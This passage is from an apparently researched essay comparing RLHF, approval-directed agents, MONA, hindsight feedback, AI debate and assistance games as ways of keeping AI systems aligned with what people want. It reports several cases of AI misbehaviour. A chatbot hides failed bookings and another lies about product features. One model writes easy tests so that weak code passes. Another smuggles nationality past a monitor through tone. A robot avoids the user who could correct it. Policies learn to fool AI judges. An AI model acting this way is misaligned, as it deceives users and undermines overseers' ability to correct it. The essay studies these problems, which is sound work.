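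Hugh seldom actually has to rate anything. His reflection is hypothetical, so Arthur can suppose that Hugh has several hours, powerful computers and a team of assistants, none of which RLHF raters have. In the medical article example, an agent like Arthur would write the accurate summary, not the one that reads well.

The drawback is that Arthur's decisions are limited by its own ability or Hugh's, whichever is weaker. In chess, Arthur plays the moves that Hugh would think best, which may not be the best moves. Christiano expects to recover some of the lost performance by having Hugh judge much smaller decisions, such as which line of play to examine next. If Hugh could think hard about each of a billion such decisions, the whole system could play far better than he does.

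The ratings also have to reflect what is at stake. Suppose Arthur thinks that a bridge has a 1% chance of collapsing and that Hugh knows whether it will. If Hugh gives 1 to the best action and 0 to any other, crossing has an expected rating of 0.99 and a detour 0.01, so Arthur crosses. Christiano would have Hugh rate actions by what the possible outcomes are worth. If a safe crossing is worth 1, a detour 0.9 and a collapse −100, the expected rating for crossing is 0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 100 = −0.01, and Arthur takes the detour.

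### Accepting correction

A machine that pursues an inferred goal may avoid the people who could correct it. In another essay on Arbital, Christiano imagines a robot delivering a parcel. The robot assigns a 60% chance to the user wanting it at home and a 40% chance to her wanting it at her office. It uses a simple form of IRL that pursues the most likely goal. One route to her home passes the restaurant where she is having lunch, and she would redirect the robot if it were going to the wrong place. But under the robot's current goal, only a home delivery counts as success. Passing the restaurant lowers its chance of success from 1 to 0.6, so it will avoid her by taking any detour that it counts as a loss of less than 0.4.

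If someone asked the user whether the robot should dodge her, she would say no. An approval-directed robot predicts this answer, so it doesn't dodge. The same applies to switching off, since a user who has firmly told a machine to stop will usually disapprove if it carries on.

The delivery robot goes wrong, however, because it treats its best guess as settled. In another remedy that Christiano describes, the robot treats the user's goal as a fact it can learn more about and judges its plans by what she turns out to want. Passing the restaurant is then worth 1 and avoiding it is worth 0.6, so the robot seeks her out. Assistance games rely on this kind of uncertainty, so the example counts against crude IRL but not against assistance games. Christiano finds this remedy more intuitively attractive, but he thinks approval is easier to use in a machine that can't do the full calculation.

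Christiano also expects approval-directed agents to fail less badly when their designers make a mistake. If Hugh were apathetic and rated everything carelessly, Arthur would do careless work, but it would not pursue a wrong goal while Hugh tried to stop it. People would soon notice the mistake, Christiano writes, unless Hugh approved of actions that concealed it. That exception matters because simulated users did teach Williams and colleagues' chatbot to hide failed bookings. They approved hastily, and would presumably have objected if they had known about the failures. The argument is therefore much stronger for considered approval than for the votes that developers collect.

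An agent that aims at approval can still infer goals. Arthur could watch what Hugh does, infer what he wants and use that to predict his ratings. Arthur would drop the inferred goal whenever it expected Hugh to object to the result, so a mistake in the inference would do less damage.

### Judging an action instead of a whole future

To give a machine a complete goal, someone would have to decide how good whole futures are, including futures very unlike the present. Christiano thinks judging an action requires much less. Suppose a machine must choose between two boxes, one of which holds a diamond, and studying them for long enough would show which. The overseer only has to judge which box is the better bet, given the machine's evidence and the time it has to think, so she doesn't need to find the diamond.

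If the target is what a person would approve of after a few hours of thought, the machine has less reflection to predict. Christiano worries that a person who thought for a very long time might stop caring about the real world or become convinced that she was living in a simulation. A few hours are unlikely to change her that much. If people later change their minds about a moral question, an approval-directed agent follows their new view, while a machine with a fixed goal may keep the old one.

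But judging actions only postpones the hard questions about value until an action depends on them. Someone who must approve or reject a dam has to weigh the people whose homes it would flood against those it would supply with water, perhaps for a century. Likewise, the person in Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' example, who is torn between political freedom and material security, may be just as torn after a few hours of thought. The argument does show that people can guide many ordinary actions without a complete account of what they value.

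It also assumes that the overseer knows everything relevant that the machine knows. If the machine has read ten thousand documents about the boxes and she has read three, her verdict is a poor guide to which bet is better.

### When the overseer cannot understand the action

Christiano proposes giving the overseer help from earlier agents. A person judges a simple agent unaided, then uses it to help her judge a slightly more capable one, and so on. This works only if the person and each agent can together evaluate the next agent's actions. If an earlier agent misses some kind of mistake, it won't help her catch that mistake in its successor, and the successor may learn to make it.

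Even experts sometimes can't recognise a good action in advance. In 2016 the program AlphaGo played a move against the Go champion Lee Sedol that top players first took for a blunder and later saw as brilliant. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) say in *MONA* that a system trained on human approval of each step would have great difficulty finding such a move. Go has exact rules for winning, so AlphaGo's developers could trust the result without understanding the move. When a task's measure of success is flawed, the overseer may be unable to tell whether a plan they don't understand is brilliant or only exploits the flaw. Approval-directed agents give up such brilliant plans to avoid the ones that exploit the flaw.

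### Three ways to handle wireheading

A machine that games its own measure of success is wireheading. Abram Demski, who researches the theory of agents, compares approval-directed agents with two other designs on this point.

An ordinary reinforcement learner tries to maximise its future reward, so it has an incentive to interfere with whatever supplies the reward. If a camera and a classifier reward it for building bridges, it can show the camera a video of a bridge. Its developers can penalise that trick, but they would have to think of every other trick as well.

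The second design uses its current measure of success to judge each plan. A plan to tamper with that measure scores badly, because tampering doesn't help achieve what the measure currently rewards, such as building a bridge. Demski puts assistance games in this group. But the measure has to reflect how much people like a plan, and a machine can often influence that. It might persuade people to want something easy to supply, as in Armstrong and Mindermann's example.

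An approval-directed agent predicts whether the overseer would approve of each action, including actions meant to manipulate her, which she would presumably reject. Demski thinks this design has its own problems, because developers have to trust the agent's model of her judgment and the agent has to compete with machines that plan ahead freely.

Trusting the model is difficult because more than one rule can fit the same training examples. If people label pictures of bridges, the rule "whatever these people labelled a bridge" fits at least as well as the rule they had in mind, and more labels can't separate the two. Similarly, a machine could learn to predict what Hugh will enter on a rating form when its developers wanted it to learn what he would think. Demski suggests asking people about imaginary cases, such as a world with bridges but nobody to label them. But people would then have to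 understand the rules the machine was considering, which is itself a hard problem.

### Whether a machine can exploit predicted approval

Arthur's estimate of Hugh's rating is a reward model, so it can have the same two gaps as any other. The prediction gap may be wider than in RLHF because developers would have far fewer examples to train on. A contractor took a few seconds to compare two short clips, while an expert might take a day to reach a considered verdict.

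Choosing the action with the highest estimate also favours actions whose ratings are overestimated. Suppose Hugh would give 1,000 actions the same rating, and Arthur's estimates have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 0.1. The estimate for the action Arthur picks will be about 0.3 too high. This does no harm if the actions are equally good. But if the estimates are too high for actions that sound persuasive, Arthur will tend to choose those.

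Christiano recognised that Hugh might wrongly approve of an action he didn't understand, and that Arthur, an agent maximising Hugh's approval, might find such an action. Christiano proposed making Arthur's internal decisions approval-directed too. Hugh would disapprove of a search for weaknesses in his own judgment, so Arthur would not begin one.

Building an approval-directed agent requires control over how a system makes its internal decisions. Christiano warns that developers have little of this control when they search for capable agents by testing their outward behaviour, and that an agent that earned approval in tests may not seek it elsewhere. RLHF has a similar limitation, because it adjusts a network according to scores for its outputs. An approval-directed agent that worked as Christiano describes would avoid exploiting its overseer, but training on approval doesn't guarantee such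 an agent. He was also cautious about a version that learned approval from examples, and would not use it where the stakes were high.

### Approving steps and rewarding results

MONA is the name of a method that trains a system on approval of single steps. Ordinary reinforcement learning favours an action for its immediate reward and for the rewards expected to follow. MONA favours it only for

immediate reward + approval,

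where approval is the overseer's estimate, made in advance, of how much the step will help later. A system trained this way can carry out long plans if the overseer sees the sense in each step. It has no incentive from training to prepare a trick in one step that pays off in another.

Farquhar and colleagues tested this at Google DeepMind. In one experiment, a Gemini 1.5 Flash model wrote test cases for a programming problem, then earned reward for writing a program that passed them. Another model checked that the test cases were correct, but not that they covered the problem. Under ordinary training, the first model learned to write correct but very easy tests, and then poor programs that passed them. With MONA and the same rewards at each step, it earned less reward, but its programs did better on a separate set of good tests.

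In a second experiment, the system rewrote a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected the loan using only the rewritten text. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the right decision, while the sign of the applicant's cash flow predicted it 70% of the time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. After ordinary training, the system conveyed nationality through the tone of the rewritten text, making the same facts sound more worrying when the applicant was English than when she was Welsh. With MONA, the system did about as well as it could without using nationality.

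The choice between steps and results also matters in Marklund and colleagues' three-state example. A policy that adds up its scores over time stalls halfway, because the raters had already allowed for the future in those scores and adding them up counts it again. A policy that looks only one step ahead moves on to the goal, because the goal's score of 99 is higher than the halfway state's 97.

RLHF often scores a chatbot one answer at a time, and an answer can count as a single step. This training already gives the chatbot no reason to set up a trick for a later answer, but it can still reward flattery within an answer. Farquhar and colleagues say that MONA doesn't solve sycophancy, since the system can still gain by making the current step look better than it is. If developers reward a whole conversation or the final result of a long task, the chatbot again has a reason to set up later tricks.

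It can also disappear if the approval depends on results. In a variant of the loan experiment, approval for the summary depended on how well a frozen copy of the decision-maker then finished the task. The system again learned to convey nationality through tone. Farquhar and colleagues conclude that approval should depend on whether a plan seems good to the overseer, not on what happens when the machine carries it out.

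"MONA: Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval Can Mitigate Multi-step Reward Hacking" doesn't recommend the method for current systems, because it sacrifices some performance and developers can still detect most exploits by other means. Removing an incentive also doesn't guarantee good behaviour, since a system might plan a trick for reasons it acquired elsewhere. The two experiments with language models had only two steps each, so they show that the protection can work, but not how much performance it would lose in a long and complicated task.

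### Feedback after the consequences

An overseer who judges in advance has to predict what will happen, and an adviser can influence her prediction. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a customer who needs a television with 8K resolution. A chatbot tells her that two models have it, although neither does. She rates the conversation highly, buys one and regrets it.

Their remedy is hindsight simulation. A simulated customer talks to the chatbot and decides what to buy, a language model simulates the result, and the rater gives a verdict only after seeing it. The simulation doesn't rely on the chatbot's claims about the product, so the chatbot can't improve the result by exaggerating.

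The researchers trained chatbots to advise on shopping, restaurants and university courses, using 10,000 comparisons for each task and a larger language model as the rater. They also calculated each customer's true utility. Buying nothing scored 0, and buying a product without the required feature scored −1. A suitable purchase scored the lowest price of any suitable product divided by the price paid, so paying $500 when $400 would have been enough scored 0.8. When the rater judged immediately, satisfaction rose during training while true utility fell, ending below zero in the shopping task. When the rater judged with hindsight, both satisfaction and true utility rose.

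Two hundred people then tried two versions of the shopping chatbot, one trained on immediate feedback and the other on hindsight. They rated the chatbot once after deciding whether to buy and again after buyers had learned whether the product met their requirement.

| Feedback used in training | Immediate rating (out of 5) | Rating in hindsight (out of 5) | True utility | Regret rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
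| Immediate | 3.74 | 2.65 | −0.16 | 64% |
| Hindsight | 3.69 | 3.71 | 0.43 | 23% |

The immediate ratings are almost the same, so a company that relied on them would have seen no reason to prefer the honest chatbot. The same people gave very different verdicts once they had one more fact, which supports considered approval as a target.

The extra fact was about the product, and participants had no need to reconsider the requirements the researchers gave them. The experiment therefore narrowed a gap in information but did not test whether hindsight helps people with unsettled values. The outcome was also easy to simulate, because a list of features determined whether each product was suitable. Training a chatbot to give career advice this way would require a simulator that could forecast someone's working life. If the simulator were too optimistic about law school, training would favour advice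 to go there.

Farquhar and colleagues object to hindsight feedback in general, and mention this method by name. They accept that it is meant to reduce flattery, but think judging by results brings back the incentive to arrange results over several steps. They would rather keep approval forward-looking and find other ways to help the rater. The danger seems small for a chatbot that answers questions about a television, and larger for an assistant that acts for its user over weeks. Christiano listed hindsight among the resources Hugh might use, so people who favour considered approval disagree about whether it should include hindsight.

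Hindsight comparisons can also hide rare disasters. Suppose crossing a bridge turns out better than taking a detour 99 times in 100, and ends in disaster the other time. A rater who always picks the option that turned out better will choose crossing 99 times in 100. If the reward model scores the advice without seeing the outcome, it will favour crossing, however bad the disaster is. Siththaranjan and colleagues found this problem with hidden context, and a rater can avoid it by scoring how good or bad each outcome was.

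### Raters with AI help

Developers can also help raters judge without showing them the consequences. One way is debate, in which two AI systems argue for opposite answers and a person decides between them. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, a set of experiments with 507 people on obscure scientific and technical subjects. They arranged for about half of the judges in each condition to start with a false belief about the subject. After judges read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. With a single AI adviser, which argued for one answer and took questions, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%, a change that could easily be chance.

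The single adviser is closer to ordinary RLHF, where nobody argues against the answer shown. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) reports a similar contrast for claims about COVID-19. Debate raised judges' accuracy by 6.9 points, while a single adviser lowered it by 1.3. But judges in Carro and colleagues' experiment chose between only two answers, so 57.6% is not far above guessing. Combining several judges' votes, weighted by their confidence, raised accuracy to 65.3%. Debaters can also win for bad reasons. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) found that presentation style alone moved people's verdicts by 8.6 points, whether or not the favoured side was right.

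AI can also help people by giving them evidence. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, had people and an AI system check 1,918 sentences written by Gemini. Individual raters were right 75.1% of the time and the AI system 87.7%. But on the 280 sentences where the AI system was least confident, it was right 60.5% of the time and a majority vote of the raters 71.3%. Sending only those sentences to people raised overall accuracy to 89.3%, and giving the people search results and quotations raised it to 91.3%. When raters also saw the AI system's verdict, explanation and confidence, they relied on it too much. The search results and quotations stopped helping once raters had more practice.

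A broader trial had less success. Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, collected judgments from 416 raters on 3,957 items, including factual questions and plans that might be unsafe. Groups of three raters were right 62.5% of the time unaided, 61.7% with an AI system that suggested up to three answers, and 64.5% with one that divided the task into parts and filled in most of them.

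These averages hide a drop in accuracy where human judgment matters most, on questions that the AI model got wrong. On those questions, raters' accuracy was 36.7% without the suggested answers and 20.6% with them. Accuracy was similarly lower with the other kind of help. Shi and colleagues caution that they did not design the comparison to establish cause. Still, raters can't protect against the assistant's mistakes if they approve of them. *Confirmation bias* (2025) identifies the same difficulty in helping people judge a system that they know is usually right.

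### Training against a helped judge

In all these trials of AI help, the systems being judged stayed the same. A policy in training adapts to its judge, so a judge who does well in a trial may do worse during training. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) tested this on maths problems in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, using a weaker AI model as the judge instead of a person. They used the correct answers only to measure progress and never showed them to the judge.

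When the policy trained on the judge's approval alone, its reward kept rising while its accuracy peaked and then fell. The researchers then also trained the same model to play a critic, and rewarded the critic more when the judge rejected a solution. Peak accuracy rose from 72.6% to 74.7%, and accuracy fell much less as training continued. Training directly on correct answers reached 77.3%, so adding the critic closed about 45% of the gap.

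The researchers gave the critic a limit of up to 150 words. In earlier runs without a limit, it wrote longer and longer criticisms and won almost every time, because the judge favoured length. An opponent can therefore expose a policy's tricks or learn to exploit the judge. The result is encouraging evidence that help can keep a judge useful during training, but the judge was a model standing in for people, who may have different weaknesses.

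### More time and unsettled values

Most of this help supplies missing information. Search results show the rater a fact she didn't have, and an opponent points out a flaw she might have missed. Some of it also saves time, since a rater with ten minutes can check a short list of quotations but not a library. None of the trials tested what happens when people just wait, although the woman with the business plan might reject the flattery after only a night's sleep. A developer could easily test this by asking some users for a second verdict a day later.

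Unsettled values are harder to study because these experiments measured success against a known answer or a fixed requirement. A person deciding whether to leave her country may have no settled preference for a rater to record. A debate could help her form one, but it could also lead her to whichever preference was argued for more persuasively. Her approval afterwards would meet all of Christiano's criteria for considered approval, but no answer key would show whether the debate had helped her reach her own decision or had made it for her.

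## Whether assistance games avoid learning approval

RLHF and approval-directed agents both aim for a person's favorable verdict, whether hasty or considered. In an assistance game, the verdict is only evidence about the person's hidden reward, so the assistant gains nothing by misleading her into a more favorable verdict. Premise 4 of the critique relies on this advantage. Outside the mathematical game, the advantage depends on how well the assistant interprets what people say and do.

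### Praise from a user who has not checked

In the earlier medical summary example, suppose the assistant has written a summary that reads well but has since found that one of the figures has no source. There is a 90% chance that the user wants an accurate summary, in which case the invented figure leaves her 10 points worse off, and a 10% chance that she only needs text to fill a page design, in which case it does her no harm. Replacing the figure takes time and leaves her 4 points worse off either way. She reads the summary and says she likes it.

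Suppose she has also read the article. If she wants accuracy, she will probably spot the figure, so she praises the summary only 5% of the time. If she wants filler, she praises it 90% of the time. By Bayes' rule, her praise raises the chance that she wants filler from 10% to

(0.1 × 0.9) / (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.05) = 67%.

Leaving the figure in now costs her 3.3 points on average, which is less than 4, so the assistant leaves it.

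If she has not read the article, she praises the summary 90% of the time whatever she wants. The 0.05 in the formula becomes 0.9, so the chance that she wants filler stays at 10%. She would lose 9 points on average if the assistant left the figure in, so it replaces the figure despite her praise. A reward model fitted to her verdicts would raise the summary's score in both cases.

If the assistant tells her about the figure and she answers reliably, it can leave the figure alone one time in ten, which reduces the average loss from 4 points to 3.6.

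### Learning what someone wants while helping

Rohin Shah and colleagues, including Russell and Dragan, describe a different advantage of assistance games in *Benefits of Assistance over Reward Learning* (2020). RLHF separates learning the reward from acting on it. In an assistance game, a single policy does both, so it can decide when to ask the human questions and what to do in the meantime.

For example, suppose an assistant has to cook dinner for someone who is equally likely to want curry or soup, but who can't answer questions for an hour. The right dish is worth 10 on time and 6 an hour late, and the wrong dish is worth nothing. An assistant that waits for her answer before it starts earns 6, and one that guesses earns 5 on average. An assistant that chops the onions, which both dishes need, and then asks might serve dinner only slightly late and earn 9.

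Such an assistant also has no reason to ask about things that won't affect its decisions. *Zero-Shot Assistance in Sequential Decision Problems* (2022) cites Shah and colleagues on this point. The paper contrasts assistance with methods that finish learning the reward before using it, and so can't direct their questions to what the task needs.

Neural networks can learn to behave like this in very small worlds. In *Learning to Interactively Learn and Assist* (2019), two agents moved around a grid and collected two kinds of object. Only one agent, the principal, knew which kind was wanted. Both agents gained a point for each right object and lost a point for each wrong one. In a version designed to test whether the assistant would seek out information, the pair averaged 4.7 points, 1.9 of them from objects the assistant collected.

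These are real gains, but they concern what a system asks and when. A system that asks good questions can still misinterpret a person's answer if that person doesn't know what the system has done.

### When the assistant is wrong about the person

In the medical example, the assistant knew whether the user had read the article. If it wrongly assumes that she has, it treats her uninformed praise as informed, raises its estimate of the probability that she wants filler to 67%, and leaves the invented figure in. Further praise makes it more certain, and if she praises a second summary with the same sort of fault, the estimate rises to 97%. The assistant ends up doing what a system trained on praise would do, even though it isn't trying to win praise.

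This result occurs only if the assistant is far too confident that she reads the articles. An assistant that thinks she is as likely to read them as not would put the chance of filler at 17% after the first summary and 18% after the second. A single compliment would persuade it to leave the figure in only if it were about 98% sure that she had read the article. Uncertainty about the person can therefore protect her from a poor guess about what she knows, but only if the assistant's model allows for people praising things they haven't checked.

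The assistant also needs a prior, meaning the probabilities it assigns to different goals before it has any evidence. If its designers had put the chance of filler at 70%, it would have left the figure in before hearing from her, and her uninformed praise would not have changed that.

*The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (2019) simulates a user who chooses repeatedly among options with unknown rewards, like someone facing a row of slot machines. She finds out what she likes by trying the options, so many of her early choices are experiments. Over 100,000 simulated runs, an assistant with the right model of how she learns improved results for most kinds of learner. An assistant that assumed she already picked the best option, apart from some random error, could leave her worse off than no assistant.

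The original assistance game also assumes that the human knows what she wants from the start. *Post mortem-ing my earliest ML research paper 7 years later*, a retrospective on the bandit paper by its first author, calls this assumption very weird and gives the example of durian, since people can't easily tell whether they'll like the fruit until they taste it. He had also hoped to cover people who don't know whether a course of action is good until they have thought about it more. Such people have the unsettled values that are hard to study with considered approval, and assistance games have no special way to handle those values.

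### Comparisons as moves in a game

Lang and colleagues regard RLHF as a special case of an assistance problem, much as Christiano and colleagues had in 2017. *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2025) describes this case as one in which the human can only pick one behaviour from each pair, and the assistant acts on what her picks suggest about her reward.

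An assistance game can use the same data as RLHF, but with a different interpretation. Standard RLHF assumes that the rater knew what she was choosing between, while the AI in an assistance game can allow for what she couldn't see.

Knowing a rater's beliefs helps an assistant learn her preferences only to the extent that her choices provide evidence of them. Even an assistant that knows exactly what she believes when she sees a clean log may be unable to tell from her choices whether she would prefer a success or a hidden failure.

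The assistant could look for better evidence, for example by showing her a success with proof attached, which a reward model fitted once to old comparisons cannot do. Or it could rely on a prior that assigns very low probability to anyone preferring a hidden failure. That prior is sensible, but it is the kind of normative assumption that Armstrong and Mindermann showed cannot be inferred from behaviour alone.

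A developer who likes comparisons could therefore adopt the critics' way of interpreting them without collecting any other kind of data.

### An assistant that builds houses

Until recently, researchers had solved assistance games only in tiny worlds with around ten possible goals. Laidlaw and colleagues tried a much larger one in Minecraft, a video game about building with blocks. A player has a blueprint of a house, and an assistant that can't see the blueprint helps build the house. The building area is 11 by 10 by 10 blocks, with ten types of block (including air), which allows more than 10^400 possible goals. Both gain 1 point when either of them correctly places or removes a block, and both lose 1 point for each mistake.

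Laidlaw and colleagues first tried PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm that developers also use for RLHF, but the resulting assistant barely helped. An uncertain assistant makes many mistakes at first, so it learned early on that placing blocks loses points, and it ended up building almost nothing. Rewarding the assistant only for its own blocks helped slightly, but the researchers warn that this no longer solves the assistance game and could be dangerous, since the assistant might gain by stopping the human from building.

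Their own algorithm, AssistanceZero, separates predicting the goal from deciding what to do. It extends AlphaZero, the program that mastered chess and Go by searching through possible moves. AlphaZero needs to know what each move leads to and what it is worth, but in an assistance game both depend on the hidden goal. AssistanceZero therefore trains a neural network to produce four things from the history of the game:

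- a probability for each type of block at each place in the finished house
- a prediction of the human's next action
- an estimate of how well the rest of the game will go
- a first suggestion of what the assistant should do

The search uses the first two to simulate the results of each possible action, and averages the reward over the houses that still seem possible. Training then moves the network's suggestions towards the actions the search ranked highest.

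With a simulated player that imitated people, the assistant reduced the player's building actions from 200 to 158. Together they completed 80% of the house, compared with 71% for the player alone. The assistant performed equally well when the researchers switched off the search after training, so the network had learned to help without it.

### Choosing a model of the player

The assistant learned by playing with a simulated human, so its usefulness to real people depended on how well the simulation matched them. Laidlaw and colleagues compared eight simulated humans. One trained with PPO to maximize reward built 79% of a house in three minutes, while real people built 25%. Another, trained to imitate 18 recorded games by five people, predicted people's actions much better but built only 9%. The best compromise combined imitation with planning and built 26%.

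The assistants trained with reward-maximising players, which resemble the noisy experts of IRL, did worst when the researchers paired them with the other simulated players. The remedy was to use data about how people play, which is easy to get for a building game.

Laidlaw and colleagues then compared their method with two kinds of imitation, using the best simulated player.

| How the assistant was trained | Player's building actions | Share of the house the assistant built |
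|---|---|---|
| No assistant | 245 | – |
| Predicting what players do | 240 | 2.3% |
| The same, then imitating an expert human assistant | 241 | 2.9% |
| Assistance game | 179 | 26.0% |

Sixteen people also built a house under four conditions, in varying order: alone, with the imitation assistant, with the AssistanceZero assistant and with an expert human helper. They rated the imitation assistant's helpfulness at 1.7 out of 5, the AssistanceZero assistant's at 3.1 and the human's at 4.0. They needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than alone and were impressed by how it responded to corrections. If a player removed one or two wrong blocks, the assistant would remove others like them.

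None of these experiments tested deception. The formal model assumes that the player sees the whole building as well as the blueprint, so the assistant has little opportunity to make bad work look good. The training also didn't use a rating that the assistant could have inflated. The assistant's performance depended on the true reward because the researchers knew the goal of every training game, calculated the reward from it and trained the network to predict that reward.

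The comparison also did not include an RLHF assistant. Laidlaw and colleagues explain that raters would find it hard to judge single actions in Minecraft, such as whether moving left is better than moving up. Their results are good evidence that assistance games can work on a large problem and that the assistant will act on its uncertainty about the goal, but they provide no evidence about whether it would recognize a mistaken human judgment.

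### When a helpful assistant hides things

Emmons and colleagues, again including Russell, study games in which each player sees only part of the situation. The assistant shares the human's goals completely, so any reason it has to hide something comes from the structure of the game, not from a flawed reward.

In their most encouraging example, an assistant installs CUDA on a remote machine with logging off. The installation works half the time. The user then decides whether to run an experiment, which is worth 1 to her if the installation worked and −2 if it failed. Without a log, running it is worth 0.5 × 1 − 0.5 × 2 = −0.5 on average, so she doesn't run it. If the assistant first turns logging on, she runs the experiment only when the installation worked, and her average payoff is 0.5 × 1 = 0.5. The best assistant therefore turns logging on and lets her see its failures, whereas RLHF trained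 the agents in Lang and colleagues' software example to suppress them.

Emmons and colleagues prove that this generalises if the assistant has no private information, meaning it observes nothing the user can't. There is always a best pair of strategies in this case in which the assistant never interferes with the user's observations. An action interferes if another action would have given the user more information while having the same effect on the world and the same immediate reward.

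An assistant that knows more than the user may help her most by hiding information. Suppose she asks for a list of the available versions of CUDA. The assistant knows which ones work with her other software, but it can't tell her and can only remove versions from the list. If the list has six versions and two work, she has a one in three chance of picking a working one at random. If the assistant hides the other four, any version she picks will work.

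This reason for hiding disappears if the assistant can tell her which versions work. Emmons and colleagues think it can still apply in practice, because messages take time to read and people don't always understand them. They also point out that if she knows the assistant's policy, she learns more from the shortened list than from the full one.

An assistant may also interfere with what a person observes in order to learn her preferences. Suppose she has to pick one of two computers for a job. She cares a lot whether a machine is built for graphics chips and only a little about who made its processor, but the assistant doesn't know which way either preference goes. Neither computer has graphics chips, so if the assistant describes them honestly, her choice reveals only the minor preference. If it falsely lists one as a graphics machine, her choice reveals the major one. The false description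 eventually benefits her, because the assistant can use what it learned when it later chooses machines for her. If she and the assistant can send each other messages, there is again a best pair of strategies in which the assistant doesn't interfere.

Communication may not help when the assistant withholds information because people make mistakes. In the third case, a user must choose between two settings for a command. One setting is worth nothing and the other is worth either 1 or 7, with equal probability. The assistant can give her the full manual, which shows the better setting's exact value, or a summary that only identifies the better setting. She chooses by the Bradley-Terry formula. With the summary, she compares an expected value of 4 with 0, picks correctly 98% of the time and gets 3.93 on average. With the manual, half the time she compares 7 with 0 and almost never errs, but the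 other half she compares 1 with 0 and picks correctly only 73% of the time. Her average is then 3.86, so a good assistant withholds the manual.

The gain is tiny and depends on taking the formula literally. A person who read "this one is better" would probably choose it however small the difference. But the example shows that an assistant's honesty can depend on its model of human error. In a simulation where a user chose among five products, Emmons and colleagues found that if her choices were close to random, the assistant did best by hiding as many products as it was allowed to, which amounted to choosing for her. This should hold even if the assistant knows less about the products than she does. An assistant that underestimated her judgement would take away decisions she could have made well.

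These assistants hide things because doing so increases the user's true reward, not because they have learned to pursue approval, so the examples don't directly refute premise 4. They do show that "no incentive to deceive" is too strong a description of assistance games. A user who found a false entry in the list of machines couldn't easily tell whether the assistant had acted for her benefit or to cover up a mistake.

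### Whether language models need assistance games

The bandit paper's first author thinks assistance games were too hard to apply to large models and complicated settings, and did not produce much as theory either. He writes that by 2022 developers had settled on training against a reward model fitted to human preferences. He describes this as a much cruder version of the same idea, with no human acting alongside the AI and no explicit account of people's uncertainty about what they want.

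A more favourable reading of this history is that RLHF already carries out a good part of Russell's programme, even if work on assistance games did little to bring this about. RLHF replaced handwritten objectives, the main target of Russell's criticism, with ones learned from people, and the chatbots it produced behave much more like assistants than like machines pursuing their own goals. Assistance games can also be useful without anyone training a system on them. In an interview on the podcast AXRP (2021), Hadfield-Menell broadly accepted the host's description of them as a method of analysis that helps designers notice the problems in specifying what they want.

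But this view credits RLHF for adopting the easiest part of the programme. A finished reward model is still a fixed objective during training, and it is still fitted to a misled rater's praise as if that praise were accurate.

Laidlaw and colleagues want to go further and replace RLHF with an assistance game in which each chat message is a move. One language model would be given a task in ordinary language and play the user, and the assistant would have to work out the task. When the conversation ended, another language model that knew the task would judge whether the assistant had completed it. For programming, the goal could be to pass a set of tests that the user never sees.

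The assistant would have reason to ask questions, because it would get no reward for a polished answer to the wrong task. It would also have less reason to deceive the simulated user, because the judge would still give it a low reward even if the user were fooled. With hidden tests, it would have reason to fix bugs that the user hadn't noticed.

The protection against deception here comes from the judge and the tests. The judge also decides from what it has been shown, so the assistant may learn to fool the judge instead. In Kenton and colleagues' experiments, a policy trained against a weaker AI judge did this on maths problems. Hidden tests are harder to cheat, but a developer can use them without an assistance game, and Wen and colleagues' models misled people much less often when the reward depended on correctness. The game adds a user with a hidden goal and a conversation long enough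 for the assistant to discover it.

### Attempts in 2026

Some of this year's work on language models comes close to the recipe. In *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026), a language model plays users whose goals come from real chat logs, in conversations of up to five exchanges. The judge that scores the conversation is given the user's goal, which is withheld from the assistant. The paper also identifies the simulated user as a source of error when the assistant is used with real people. This is the human-model problem from Minecraft, but people's behaviour varies much more here.

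*Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (2026) takes the reward from the simulated user itself. Small assistants trained this way met more of the objective requirements on a test of 1,024 tasks than assistants trained with an outside judge, and needed much less computing power to train. This weakens the case for the recipe, which relies on an outside judge to catch what the user misses. But an assistant can meet a list of requirements and still mislead its user when it has the chance, and an assistant rewarded by its user would still gain from misleading her in ways she couldn't detect.

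*Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) gives the first efficient algorithms with guarantees for repeated games between a human and an assistant. Success is measured by how far the pair falls short of the best joint strategy. The guarantee concerns how both players learn, so it is of limited use if real people learn differently. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) reports that planning in assistance games is still too slow for a robot to do as it works. It offers a shortcut that is exact when a single step is enough to resolve the robot's uncertainty about the goal, which won't often be true of a long conversation.

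Other researchers have stopped trying to infer rewards. One reason, given in *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024), is that a slightly wrong reward can make an assistant directly harmful. An assistant can instead try to increase a person's empowerment, which is roughly her ability to bring about the changes she wants. In *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (2025), Ellis, Myers and colleagues trained a coding assistant this way, using existing text and no human feedback. In an 18-person study, participants preferred it to a strong alternative 78% of the time, and it made 38% fewer suggestions.

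An assistant like this never has to interpret praise, so it can't misinterpret it, but it also has no estimate of what the person wants. For example, it might give the man who bets his savings at roulette more ways to place a bet. The researchers still judged its success partly by which assistant people preferred.

A direct test of premise 4 could use the booking conversations from Williams and colleagues, where training on users' votes taught a chatbot to hide failed bookings. Training a second chatbot on the votes of a judge who sees the failures would probably prevent most of this, but it would only show the benefit of a better-informed judge. Testing the assistance-game claim requires a third chatbot that gets the same votes as the first but interprets them using a model of what the user could see. If it reported the failed bookings, the improvement would come from treating the votes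 as evidence. The researchers would then have to repeat the test with a slightly wrong model of the user, because that is the only kind a developer will have.
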